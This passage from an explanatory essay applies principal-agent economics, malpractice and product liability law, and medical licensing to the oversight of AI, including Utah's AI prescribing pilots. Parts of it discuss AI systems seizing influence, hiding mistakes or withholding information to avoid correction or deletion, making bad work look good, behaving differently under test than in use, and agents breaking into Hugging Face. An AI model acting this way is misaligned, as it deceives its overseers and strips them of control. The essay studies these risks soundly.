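so the bonus must be at least 100. With a bonus of 100 she can expect 80 in pay. Careful work costs her 30, which leaves her 50 better off than if she had refused the case. That 50 is an agency rent, meaning what an agent gains beyond the cost of its work because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does.

The rent equals what she would earn by doing the minimum, because she would still win the 100 half the time. The client has to make careful work at least as profitable.

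The rent also causes waste. If the client could watch the lawyer work, he would pay her 30 to prepare whenever winning was worth more than 100 to him. Because he can't, careful work costs him 80, and he will pay for it only if winning is worth more than about 267. In cases worth between 100 and 267, he will settle for a badly prepared lawyer, although good preparation would be worth more than it costs.

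Competition between lawyers does not remove the rent. A rival might offer to take the case for a bonus of 60, but she would then earn 30 by doing the minimum and only 18 by preparing, so a sensible client would turn her down.

A lawyer with savings costs less to motivate. She works because she ends up 100 better off if she wins than if she loses, and part of that gap can be a penalty she pays from her savings when she loses.

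| Penalty if she loses | Payment if she wins | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

With 50 at stake she earns no rent, and the client pays no more than he would if he could watch her.

Checking her work has a similar effect. Suppose someone inspects her files and has an even chance of spotting minimal preparation, which would lose her any bonus. Doing the minimum then earns her only 0.25*b* on average, so a bonus of about 55 is enough and her rent falls to about 14. If the inspector always spotted it, the rent would disappear.

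The rent grows when results depend less on effort. If careful preparation raised her chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.6, the bonus would have to be 300 and the rent 150. This is bad for patients, because they often die under good doctors and recover under bad ones.

Bonuses can also distort an expert's work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on economic research showing that when an agent has several tasks, it can be better to weaken the reward for the one that is easy to measure. A surgeon paid only for her patients' survival would have little reason to spend time on their pain.

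No contract can cover every situation, because people do not foresee everything and it may be too expensive for a court to check whether someone kept a promise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts work anyway because laws, customs and the threat of losing valuable relationships fill the gaps. For example, a client does not need a clause forbidding his lawyer to bribe the judge, because bribery is already illegal.

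### What malpractice suits achieve

A patient injured by a careless surgeon can sue for damages. This resembles the penalty in the table if patients sue careless surgeons much more often than careful ones. The Harvard Medical Practice Study tested whether they do, using 1984 hospital records from New York State. *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients* reports that treatment injured the patient in 3.7 per cent of 30,121 hospital stays. It attributes 27.6 per cent of these injuries to negligence, or about one negligent injury per hundred stays.

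Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, then matched the records with legal claims. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated that 1.53 per cent of such injuries led to a claim. Across the state there was one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, but this ratio overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because most claims in the sample concerned injuries that the reviewers did not consider negligent.

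If 1.53 per cent of injured patients file claims, a hospital profits from a shortcut that saves it $1,000 per patient injured unless the average claim costs more than about $65,000. Doctors usually carry insurance, which further weakens the threat of a claim. If careful doctors also face claims, being careful protects them less.

These figures are old, but later research on whether the threat of lawsuits improves care has also been discouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published since 1990, most of which found no link between doctors' legal risk and the quality of care.

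| What the studies measured | Studies | Found no link | Found some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths in other kinds of care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety | 12 | 7 | 5 |

*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial on the review, argues that the review may have been biased towards finding no effect because it combined studies of subtle legal changes with studies of claims and insurance premiums. Doctors tend to know the law poorly, and they will not change how they work in response to a legal change they have not heard about.

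Some of the best evidence that liability deters carelessness comes from laws that weakened liability. Several American states have capped damages for pain and suffering, and *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that certain preventable, non-fatal injuries in hospitals became more common after caps. The study compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*.

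Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found no decline in quality after states capped malpractice damages, but they found signs that care improved when a state raised the legal standard of care. If they are right, the standard that courts apply, usually on the evidence of other doctors, matters more for quality than the size of the awards.

Most of this research compares stronger and weaker threats of lawsuits. The American military comes closer to having no threat, because active-duty members cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals. Their families can, and so can service members treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which changed where patients went, to separate the effect of the law from other differences. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits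 cut spending on hospital stays by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. However, military doctors also treat family members who can sue, and may treat all patients in much the same way.

The evidence suggests that lawsuits make doctors only slightly more careful, if at all. Liability had a much larger effect in the laboratory market for treatments, where sellers could not evade it. If doctors are mostly careful anyway, licensing or their own standards probably explain more of this than lawsuits do. Lawsuits may still be a good defence against deliberate abuse, since a patient who refuses surgery knows at once if the surgeon has operated anyway.

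### Do cleverer agents take more?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people might gradually lose control of society to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police. He also suggested that some systems would come to seek influence and might eventually seize resources outright. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that the large literature on agents does not support this fear.

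Hanson pointed out that economists who study agency usually assume agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, yet their models typically produce modest rents. He also expected rents to grow roughly in step with the value of the work. If people got twice as much done through their agents, they would lose about twice as much to them and still be better off. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer advisers, and suspected the child would do better. He thought anyone who believed AI was radically different should have to argue for it.

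The lawyer's case partly supports him. Suppose a more talented lawyer wins with probability 0.95 when she prepares and 0.5 when she does not. She needs a bonus of only 67, so her rent falls from 50 to 33, and the client wins more often and pays less.

But talent can also make careless work look good. Suppose a client hires a surveyor to inspect a house and can judge her report only by whether it seems convincing. Careful reports convince him with probability 0.8. If a cleverer surveyor's careless reports convince him with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, the bonus needed to make her work carefully rises from 100 to 300, and her rent rises from 50 to 210. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training similarly made language models better at making bad work look good.

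Hanson claimed only that cleverer agents are no more troublesome if everything else stays the same. He also listed things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and actions, being unique, and being able to coordinate easily. A far more capable AI would probably be harder to manage in all these ways, since nobody could follow all its reasoning, no human could replace it, and its copies might cooperate.

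In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, answered Hanson with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector deposed him and became Richard III. Edward probably died in the Tower of London. The Empress Dowager Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days.

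One reader objected that Armstrong had chosen only the failures. To establish that a gap in ability is dangerous, he would need to show that advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, which he did not try to do. But his main point does not depend on that comparison. He argued that economists find modest rents because they study places where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, and that agents betray people when they can get away with it.

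Suppose the lawyer's client also leaves 2,000 with her for safekeeping. If she steals it and escapes, she keeps it. If the police catch her, she loses her career and her freedom, which together are worth 1,000 to her. Honest work brings her a rent of 50, so stealing pays only if her chance of escape is above 35 per cent. If she were certain to escape, the client could keep her honest only by paying her a rent of 2,000, as much as she could steal.

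Other critics of Hanson argue that the models leave out the feature that matters most, a client who is less able than the agent. Economists have written very few models with such a client. They nearly always assume that the client knows everything the agent could do and is unsure only of what the agent did.

Suppose the lawyer could also bribe the judge, which would cost her 10 and raise her chance of winning to 0.9. With the bonus of 100, she would gain 80 from bribery and 50 from careful work. A client who had not thought of bribery, and so could not plan for it, would be paying her to commit a crime in his name. A far more capable AI would have many options that had never occurred to the people giving it instructions.

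The critics add that rent is too narrow a measure of the danger. A regent might earn an ordinary rent for years, spend it on soldiers and then depose the king. An economist measuring rent would count the regent's pay but not the coup. Christiano has said his scenario does not need unusually large rents. He worries that AI systems would accumulate ordinary rents until they had more influence over the future than people did.

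Hanson replied that critics can complain about the assumptions of any theory in any field, and that human clients are also unaware of much that their agents could do. If this ignorance caused a large share of real problems, he argued, economists would have had good reason to model it. He thought the critics should either show that ignorance about AI is different in kind or scale, or build the missing models themselves. The critics accepted that the ignorance would have to be on a far greater scale than in ordinary cases, and that this counts against their scenario if the past is a good guide. But they thought a sudden, very large gap in intelligence would fairly naturally lead to ignorance on that scale.

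Hanson has the stronger case when an AI is only a little better than the best humans, because courts, police and rival experts could still enforce a contract with it. A far more capable AI differs in scale by definition, and we cannot simply assume that contracts with it would be enforceable. Hanson also said that it was too early to work on such problems before anyone knew the details, but that was more persuasive in 2019 than it has been since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

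### An agent with nothing to lose

An AI has no savings for a client to claim and no career to lose. To deter it, people would need to be able to take away something it wanted.

Developers could try to give an AI something to lose, such as extra computing time earned for good work or money of its own that a court could take. But an AI with enough money to fear losing it might also have enough to buy influence. Harsher threats could also backfire, because an AI that expected its developers to delete it for one serious mistake would have a strong reason to hide the mistake.

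In practice, developers rely on training, which scores an AI's behaviour with a reward function, a rule that assigns values to its actions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this rule to a contract, because AI designers, like people who draft contracts, cannot anticipate everything. But a bonus pays a lawyer to act against her wishes without changing them, while training is meant to produce a system that does the right thing without pay. If training succeeded completely, the AI would need no further incentive, but if it failed, developers might not know what the AI wanted or, therefore, what to offer it.

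Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider a powerful AI that expects people to rewrite its reward function and might withhold information to keep the old one. They suggest that people might have to offer it something it already values in return for accepting the change. This offer would effectively be a rent, and people could make it only while they still had something the AI valued.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A supervising system cannot see everything a subordinate has read, how it reached its answer, or whether it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper describes economic remedies that combine limits on what can happen with payments and penalties. Limits are easier than payments and penalties to impose on an AI that owns nothing,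 but they work only against actions that somebody has thought to block.

### The new European rules

Courts do not try to deter the AI itself. Criminal law generally requires intent, and *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) calls this requirement a hurdle when an AI system caused the criminal act. Civil liability falls on companies, which have money to lose and managers who want to avoid losing it.

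The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is due to apply to products that go on sale or into service from 9 December 2026. European law already made manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods without proof of carelessness, a rule called strict liability. The directive extends this rule to software, including AI systems and cloud services, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. Member states have to write it into their own laws, and in June only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany published its act on 27 October.

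Suppose an AI system that controls a family's heating lets the boiler overheat and the house burns down. The family must show that the system was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the fire. If their claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective. German courts will also be able to demand evidence from suppliers and regulators, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

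The family may have the evidence and still not understand it. If the system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the fire, once the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. It cannot avoid paying by relying on its terms of service or by showing that the fault came from one of its own later software updates.

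These rules reduce an expert's advantage over a layperson, because the company loses if it hides what it knows. That should make claims easier to win than malpractice suits, where the patient has to prove negligence. But the family knew to sue because it noticed the fire. People who never learn that an AI has harmed them will not sue, just as most of the New York patients didn't. Most claims also expire ten years after the product goes on sale, which is too soon for harm that takes decades to appear.

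### Where suing the company stops

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property and data. If an AI agent loses someone's savings without causing any of these harms, that person has no claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026, in French) reports that JPMorgan already leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

The directive also does not cover products that have not reached the market. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither sold the product nor put it into service. The new rules would probably not have helped Hugging Face, both because the attack took place during a test and because the victim was a company. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that such incidents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible for harm that occurs before commercial release.

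The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Centre-right members opposed the idea, arguing that the EU's AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Sam Altman has suggested a liability scheme for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products, but any new law is years away.

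Damages probably have their greatest effect before release, when a company that expects to pay for an AI's actions has a reason not to release one it cannot control. The European Union directive weakens this effect, because a company normally does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of highly capable AI would be likely to use this defence. It might succeed if an AI could hide its real aims from every known test, unless the court decided that the developer should have found the problem.

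The threat of liability also stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing £1 trillion of damage. Removing that risk would be worth £1 billion to society. A company worth £100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is £100 million, which is the most it would spend on prevention on financial grounds alone. Governments could require companies to buy insurance, but insurers can run out of money too. The directive allows member states to compensate the victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, preferably without public money. These schemes help victims but do not make the AI safer, and if the AI is already out of its developer's control, bankrupting the developer will not stop it.

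## Licensing and professional discipline

A court can order a careless surgeon to pay damages, but it usually leaves her free to keep operating. A licensing board can stop her. Licensing has four parts. An entry test keeps out people who lack the skill, and the law forbids anyone without a licence to do the work. Supervision continues after entry, through compulsory training and the investigation of complaints. Finally, the board can take the licence away, which ends a career that took ten years or more to enter.

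The parts depend on one another. Without the monopoly, passing the test would only be a recommendation, and a surgeon who lost her licence could keep practising. If licences could not be removed, a doctor who did well in a few days of exams would keep the right to practise for life.

### Do entry rules protect patients?

The best evidence that licensing rules can protect patients comes from midwives. American states and cities introduced licensing requirements for midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used these differences to estimate the effect of the requirements. They found that licensing cut deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 per cent and may have slightly reduced deaths among infants. Roughly 700 American mothers died for every 100,000 births in this period, so a cut of that size would have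 prevented about 50 deaths per 100,000 births.

Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, found no such benefit from stricter rules for dentists. Every state licensed dentists, so they compared strict states with lenient ones. According to NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health*, a state counted as strict if fewer than 80 per cent of candidates passed its examination and it limited the entry of dentists licensed elsewhere. In lenient states more than 90 per cent passed, and dentists could move in more easily. Kleiner and Kudrle compared the teeth of Air Force recruits who had lived in different states, and found that strict licensing raised prices without improving dental health.

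The two results are compatible because the midwife laws set a minimum standard where there had been none, while the harder dental examination mainly kept out some people who had already finished dental school. An entry test probably does most of its good by excluding untrained people, and making it harder than that requires increasingly protects practitioners who are already licensed. The dental study may have missed some benefits, because the recruits were young and the effects of poor dentistry can take decades to appear.

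In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a website where people hire tradesmen for home improvements. Their data covered more than a million requests for work in 2015, according to JLC's *Licensing Status Not Important to Consumers*. Confirmation of a tradesman's licence appeared on the website at varying times, which let the researchers isolate its effect on customers. Customers cared much more about reviews and prices than about licences. Where licensing rules were stricter, fewer tradesmen competed and prices were higher, but customers gave no better reviews and were no more likely to use the website again.

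This is good evidence about painters but weak evidence about electricians, because customers can review an electrician's manners and punctuality, but bad wiring may work for years before it starts a fire. Much of an electrician's work is a credence good, the kind of work licensing is mainly meant for.

In 2023 the economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas studied occupations that only some states license. They estimated that customers valued licensed work more, which made up for about 80 per cent of the increase in price. Workers and customers together still lost about 12 per cent of the value they got from the occupation, mostly because workers had to spend time and money to qualify. Every state licenses doctors, so this result does not apply to medicine.

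The wider literature is also mixed. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020), a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, cites a review of 19 studies of licensing and consumer outcomes. Three found that licensing improved outcomes, four found that it worsened them, and the other 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral.

### How a board disciplines a doctor

Each American state has at least one medical board, where doctors usually hold most of the seats and members of the public hold a few. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter to the state government, and all 11 were doctors or physician assistants.

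A complaint goes first to the board's staff, who decide whether it concerns something the board can punish. If it does, investigators collect the records, and a doctor in the same field judges whether the care fell below the accepted standard. The board can then drop the case, agree a penalty with the doctor or bring charges at a hearing. Penalties range from a reprimand to supervised probation, suspension and the loss of the licence, and the doctor can appeal to the courts. Few complaints lead to charges. California's board, for example, receives roughly 10,000 complaints a year and brings charges against a few hundred doctors.

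John Harris and Elena Byhoff of the University of Michigan counted 21,647 disciplinary actions by medical boards across the country between 2010 and 2014, according to Fierce Healthcare. In 5,137 of these, the doctor lost their licence through revocation, suspension or surrender. Each year about four doctors in 1,000 faced some action, so roughly one in 1,000 lost a licence at least temporarily.

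State medical boards' rates of serious disciplinary action ranged from 2.13 per 1,000 doctors in the most lenient state to 7.93 in the strictest. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* attributes all such differences to the boards, because doctors in one state are no more likely to be incompetent or dishonest than doctors in another. That is probably too strong, since Harris suggested that states might also differ in how much misconduct occurs and how much of it people report (The Hospitalist). But he and Byhoff found no significant link between disciplinary rates and the number of doctors or how states handle malpractice, and it is hard to believe that doctors in one state behave almost four times as badly as in another. Harris also admitted that nobody knows the right rate (Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly,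 Punishments Vary by State*).

Boards learn of most misconduct from patients rather than colleagues, who are better able to recognise it. Whether patients complain often depends more on how the doctor spoke to them afterwards than on how serious the mistake was.

David Studdert and colleagues found in 2016 that about 1 per cent of American doctors accounted for 32 per cent of the malpractice claims that insurers paid over ten years. Because claims are concentrated in this way, some boards open an investigation when a doctor reaches a set number of settlements within a certain time, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). This rule identifies only doctors whose patients sue, and very few injured patients do.

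The case of Christopher Duntsch shows how slowly a board can act even when colleagues complain. He began operating on spines around Dallas in 2011. More than 30 of his 38 patients there suffered serious harm, and two died. One hospital let him resign without reporting him to the national data bank that hospitals consult before hiring. Robert Henderson, a surgeon who had tried to repair one of the operations, complained to the Texas Medical Board in the summer of 2012. The board did not suspend Duntsch until June 2013, and he kept operating in the meantime. A jury sentenced him to life in prison in 2017.

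Losing a licence ends a doctor's right to treat people, but not the doctor's influence over what they believe. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a paper suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journalist Brian Deer exposed his conflicts of interest in 2004. Britain's General Medical Council began a hearing in 2007 that took 217 days, and in May 2010 it struck Wakefield off for serious misconduct, which included subjecting children to invasive tests without proper ethical approval. He could no longer practise in Britain, but he moved his campaign against vaccines to the United States.

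### A means of removal and a monopoly

The same law that lets the public remove a bad doctor also makes people more dependent on doctors as a group. The subtraction rule from Emerson's theory shows both effects. Suppose a licensed doctor's treatment is worth 100 to a patient, and an unlicensed healer's is worth 50. If the law bans the healer, and the patient's best remaining alternative to a doctor is a pharmacist's advice, worth 20, his dependence on the profession rises from 50 (100 − 50) to 80 (100 − 20).

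A patient depends little on his own doctor as long as other doctors compete to treat him. A licensing board can therefore strike off one doctor with little harm to her patients, although no board could strike off every doctor. A board has more reason to hesitate before striking off the only surgeon within 200 miles.

American doctors gained much of their power by controlling entry to their profession, and other professions have tried the same. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board when it sent dozens of letters ordering non-dentists, who charged less, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board is subject to competition law unless the state actively supervises it. The ruling lets experts keep judging other experts but requires someone outside the profession to oversee how they use their monopoly.

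### Utah's AI prescribers

Licensing laws generally assume that the licence holder is human, as the law firm Quarles points out in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Utah is now testing what happens without that assumption. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for particular companies. In January 2026 the state allowed Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions. On 5 October, Nolla Health's AI system became the first to write new ones, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

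| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs at first, none of them controlled substances | Write new prescriptions for eight acne treatments applied to the skin |
| A doctor checks before the pharmacy gets the order | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor checks every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
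| Later checks | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | At least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month |
| Length | 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 | One year, with up to two more |
| The licensing board's part | Learned of it after the launch | Met the company first and chose the doctor who oversees the reviews |

Doctronic's system checks the patient's identity, reads the label on the old bottle and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and it may not change a dose. The drugs it can renew include treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

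Neither system has a licence. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promises not to enforce the law against unlicensed practice while Doctronic keeps to the terms. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely because her name is on a renewal that the AI authorised. An injured patient can still sue the company. Doctronic has no licence for the state to revoke, but either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which for the state is simpler than a disciplinary hearing.

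The Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state on 20 April asking it to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps refilling a prescription may stay on the wrong drug for months or years. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was only advisory. They also objected that board members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

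The board's members belong to the professions whose work the AI would take over, so their objection deserves the same scrutiny as the North Carolina dentists' letters. But they are also the people best placed to see a clinical mistake, and their objection had some effect. The state dropped two drugs from the list, and Nolla had to meet the board before starting. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for stronger safeguards.

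Utah has since allowed two more pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercises (Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026)), and has about 40 more proposals to consider. Pennsylvania has taken a harder line, and its State Board of Medicine filed a complaint on 1 May. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), which covers enforcement against AI chatbots, calls this the first action of its kind by a state medical board.

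### What an entry test shows

The first five months of Doctronic's pilot amounted to an entry test. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. The AI sent the other 28 per cent to a doctor, and in about a third of these the doctors thought it had been too cautious.

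These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors judged it. The health law scholar Michelle Mello criticised the pilot for having no planned independent evaluation (Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*), and the state has since started one.

The sample is too small to rule out rare dangerous mistakes. If there are none among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be about one in 80. If there are none among all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, it could still be about one in 400. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream but not for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list.

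Agreement with doctors also becomes less informative as an AI improves. A 91 per cent agreement rate could mean that the doctors are always right and the AI is right 91 per cent of the time, or the reverse. Today a second doctor can often settle who was wrong, but if the AI were far more capable, only the AI could detect some of the doctors' mistakes.

Relying on an entry test also means assuming that the candidate will behave afterwards as she did during it. A medical student can fake patience with an actor playing a patient much more easily than she can fake knowledge of anatomy. Examinations measure what someone can do much better than what she will choose to do, so boards rely on later supervision to check her conduct.

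Software can be designed to behave differently under test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the conditions of an official emissions test and to clean their exhaust properly only then. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the software, but a capable AI might work out for itself when it was being tested, and current models can already often tell.

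The best defence is to check real work after it is finished, because then the AI has no test to recognise. The later stages in Utah do this by sampling. Suppose the AI authorises ten dangerous renewals in a month. If doctors review a random 5 per cent of all renewals, they have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and if they review 10 per cent, the chance is about 65 per cent. Over several months they would very probably find the problem.

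Sampling would catch an AI that is careless or cheats regularly, but not one that is waiting for a better opportunity. It is also useful only if the reviewer can recognise a bad decision.

### Withdrawing a system that many people use

When a board removes a doctor, perhaps 2,000 patients have to find another. A regulator that withdraws an AI model removes every copy at once, which has the advantage that the software cannot start again elsewhere, as Duntsch did by moving between hospitals. The regulator may also be able to restore an earlier version without the fault. But every patient who relied on the model loses it on the same day.

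Aviation regulators did something similar in March 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX around the world. Two of these airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, because faulty sensor readings made flight-control software push the nose down. Regulators acted within days of the second crash, and the aircraft did not carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020. Airlines lost a great deal of money, but they had fewer than 400 of these aircraft among many thousands of others, so passengers could still travel.

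Withdrawing an AI system gets much harder as its share of the work grows. Suppose an AI handles some prescription renewals and doctors handle the rest, with no spare staff. If a regulator withdraws the AI when it handles 5 per cent of renewals, doctors have to do about 5 per cent more. If it handles half, they have to do twice as many, and if it handles 90 per cent, ten times as many. Utah can end its pilots easily because almost all its patients still get their prescriptions from people.

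To keep this power, a regulator could limit the share of a service that any one model may provide, and set that limit before anyone depends on the model. Closely related models would have to count as one, because they are likely to have the same faults. The limit would also be unpopular, since some patients would have to accept a slower or more expensive service to avoid a danger that might never appear.

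### Who could examine it?

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, lists a physician-style licence for AI among several ideas for long-term regulation. The federal Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. These steps reproduce most of what a doctor goes through, but other doctors supervise a human resident, and the licensing of doctors is largely a check by their peers.

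Part of the checking in Utah is already automatic. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement with the state, includes a language model that reviews every patient conversation. Doctors will read far fewer once the early stages are over. Automatic review is a sensible way to catch ordinary errors, provided that the reviewing model does not make the same errors as the model it checks.

The company that makes a system usually knows the most about it, so examiners tend to rely on the company. The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and congressional investigators later concluded that the agency had not properly understood the software that caused the crashes. An AI developer would be tempted, as Boeing was, to play down problems, and even the developer might not understand a far more capable AI.

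Another idea in Utah's presentation is to base approval on structured clinical trials, which would avoid this problem. A board of ordinary doctors or statisticians could read the results, so trials would be a reasonable entry test for prescribing.

Boards discipline doctors who fall below the standard of a competent colleague. If such trials showed that an AI was much safer than any doctor at prescribing, competent doctors would follow its recommendations, and a doctor who regularly overruled it might eventually lose her licence. Enforcing that standard would probably save lives, but it would also drive out the people who could take over if a regulator had to withdraw the AI. A board could keep a separate licence for doctors who practise without AI, but it would have to explain to patients why it was licensing doctors who were less safe at prescribing than the AI.

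## Professional norms and the servant's own values

Licensing boards, courts and auditors can act only on misconduct that somebody notices. A surgeon can recommend an operation she privately doubts, or rush the end of one before a holiday, and nobody may ever know. Most surgeons would not do either, even if they were certain to get away with it, because they have standards of their own.

### Why patients rely on a doctor's conscience

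The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) why medicine does not work like an ordinary market. A patient cannot try out an operation before he has it, and he knows too little to enforce a standard of care. He therefore has to leave many choices to the doctor, and he wants some assurance that she will use her knowledge for his benefit. Arrow argued that her obligation to do her best is part of what she sells, although the patient cannot properly inspect that part.

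People therefore expected things of doctors that they would not expect of a salesman. Doctors almost never advertised or competed openly on price. They were supposed to give advice without considering their own income, and third parties trusted them to certify whether someone was ill, even if the patient hoped for a different answer. Arrow thought patients would stop trusting a doctor who even seemed to want to earn as much as possible. He believed these expectations had some effect, even if doctors did not always meet them.

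Eliot Freidson criticised the medical profession's self-government in 1970 but later defended professional control of work. In *Professionalism* (2001) he compared it with a free market, where consumers are in command, and a bureaucracy, where managers are. He worried less about professionals losing their privileges than about them losing the independence to object when others wanted to use their knowledge only for profit or efficiency. If an insurer wants a patient to leave hospital too early, the patient needs a doctor who will refuse. Professional standards therefore protect patients from insurers and doctors' employers as well as from doctors themselves.

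### How professionals acquire their standards

A surgeon trains for ten years or more, mostly among people who already hold the profession's standards. She learns which shortcuts her teachers despise, and she comes to want the respect of colleagues who can tell good work from bad. Eventually she thinks of herself as a surgeon, and seriously betraying a patient would damage her sense of who she is. Many doctors also swear a public oath and risk their honour if they break it. By 1992 nearly all American medical schools used some version of the Hippocratic Oath. However, Attema et al. (2021) point out that although training plays a major part in forming doctors' values, there is surprisingly little direct evidence about how altruistic doctors are or how they become so.

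A dentist who earns 300 francs from a needless filling has little to fear for her reputation, because the patient will almost never find out. But if she would think less of herself afterwards, and would give up 400 francs to avoid that feeling, she will refuse even if she is certain that nobody will ever know. The same scruple would not stop her if she could make 5,000 francs. Some dentists would not do it for any sum, but patients cannot easily tell which ones.

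### When norms hold and when they give way

*Professional norms and physician behavior* (Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter, 2014) reports an experiment with 132 German medical students that tested whether the Hippocratic Oath itself affects behaviour. Each student decided how much of a benefit to give to another student or a charity. About a quarter first answered a survey question that included a modern version of the oath. When giving cost only the student's own money, those who had seen the oath gave 48 per cent of the maximum on average, compared with 33 per cent for the others.

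The students then played games in which a group of other people paid for the gift, which always cost the group more than it was worth to the recipient. Those who had seen the oath gave about 25 per cent more in these games too, so it had also made them more willing to spend other people's money. Kesternich and colleagues note that the oath tells doctors to put the patient first and does not mention the cost of treatment. The experiment involved only a few euros, and the effect may have worn off as the games went on.

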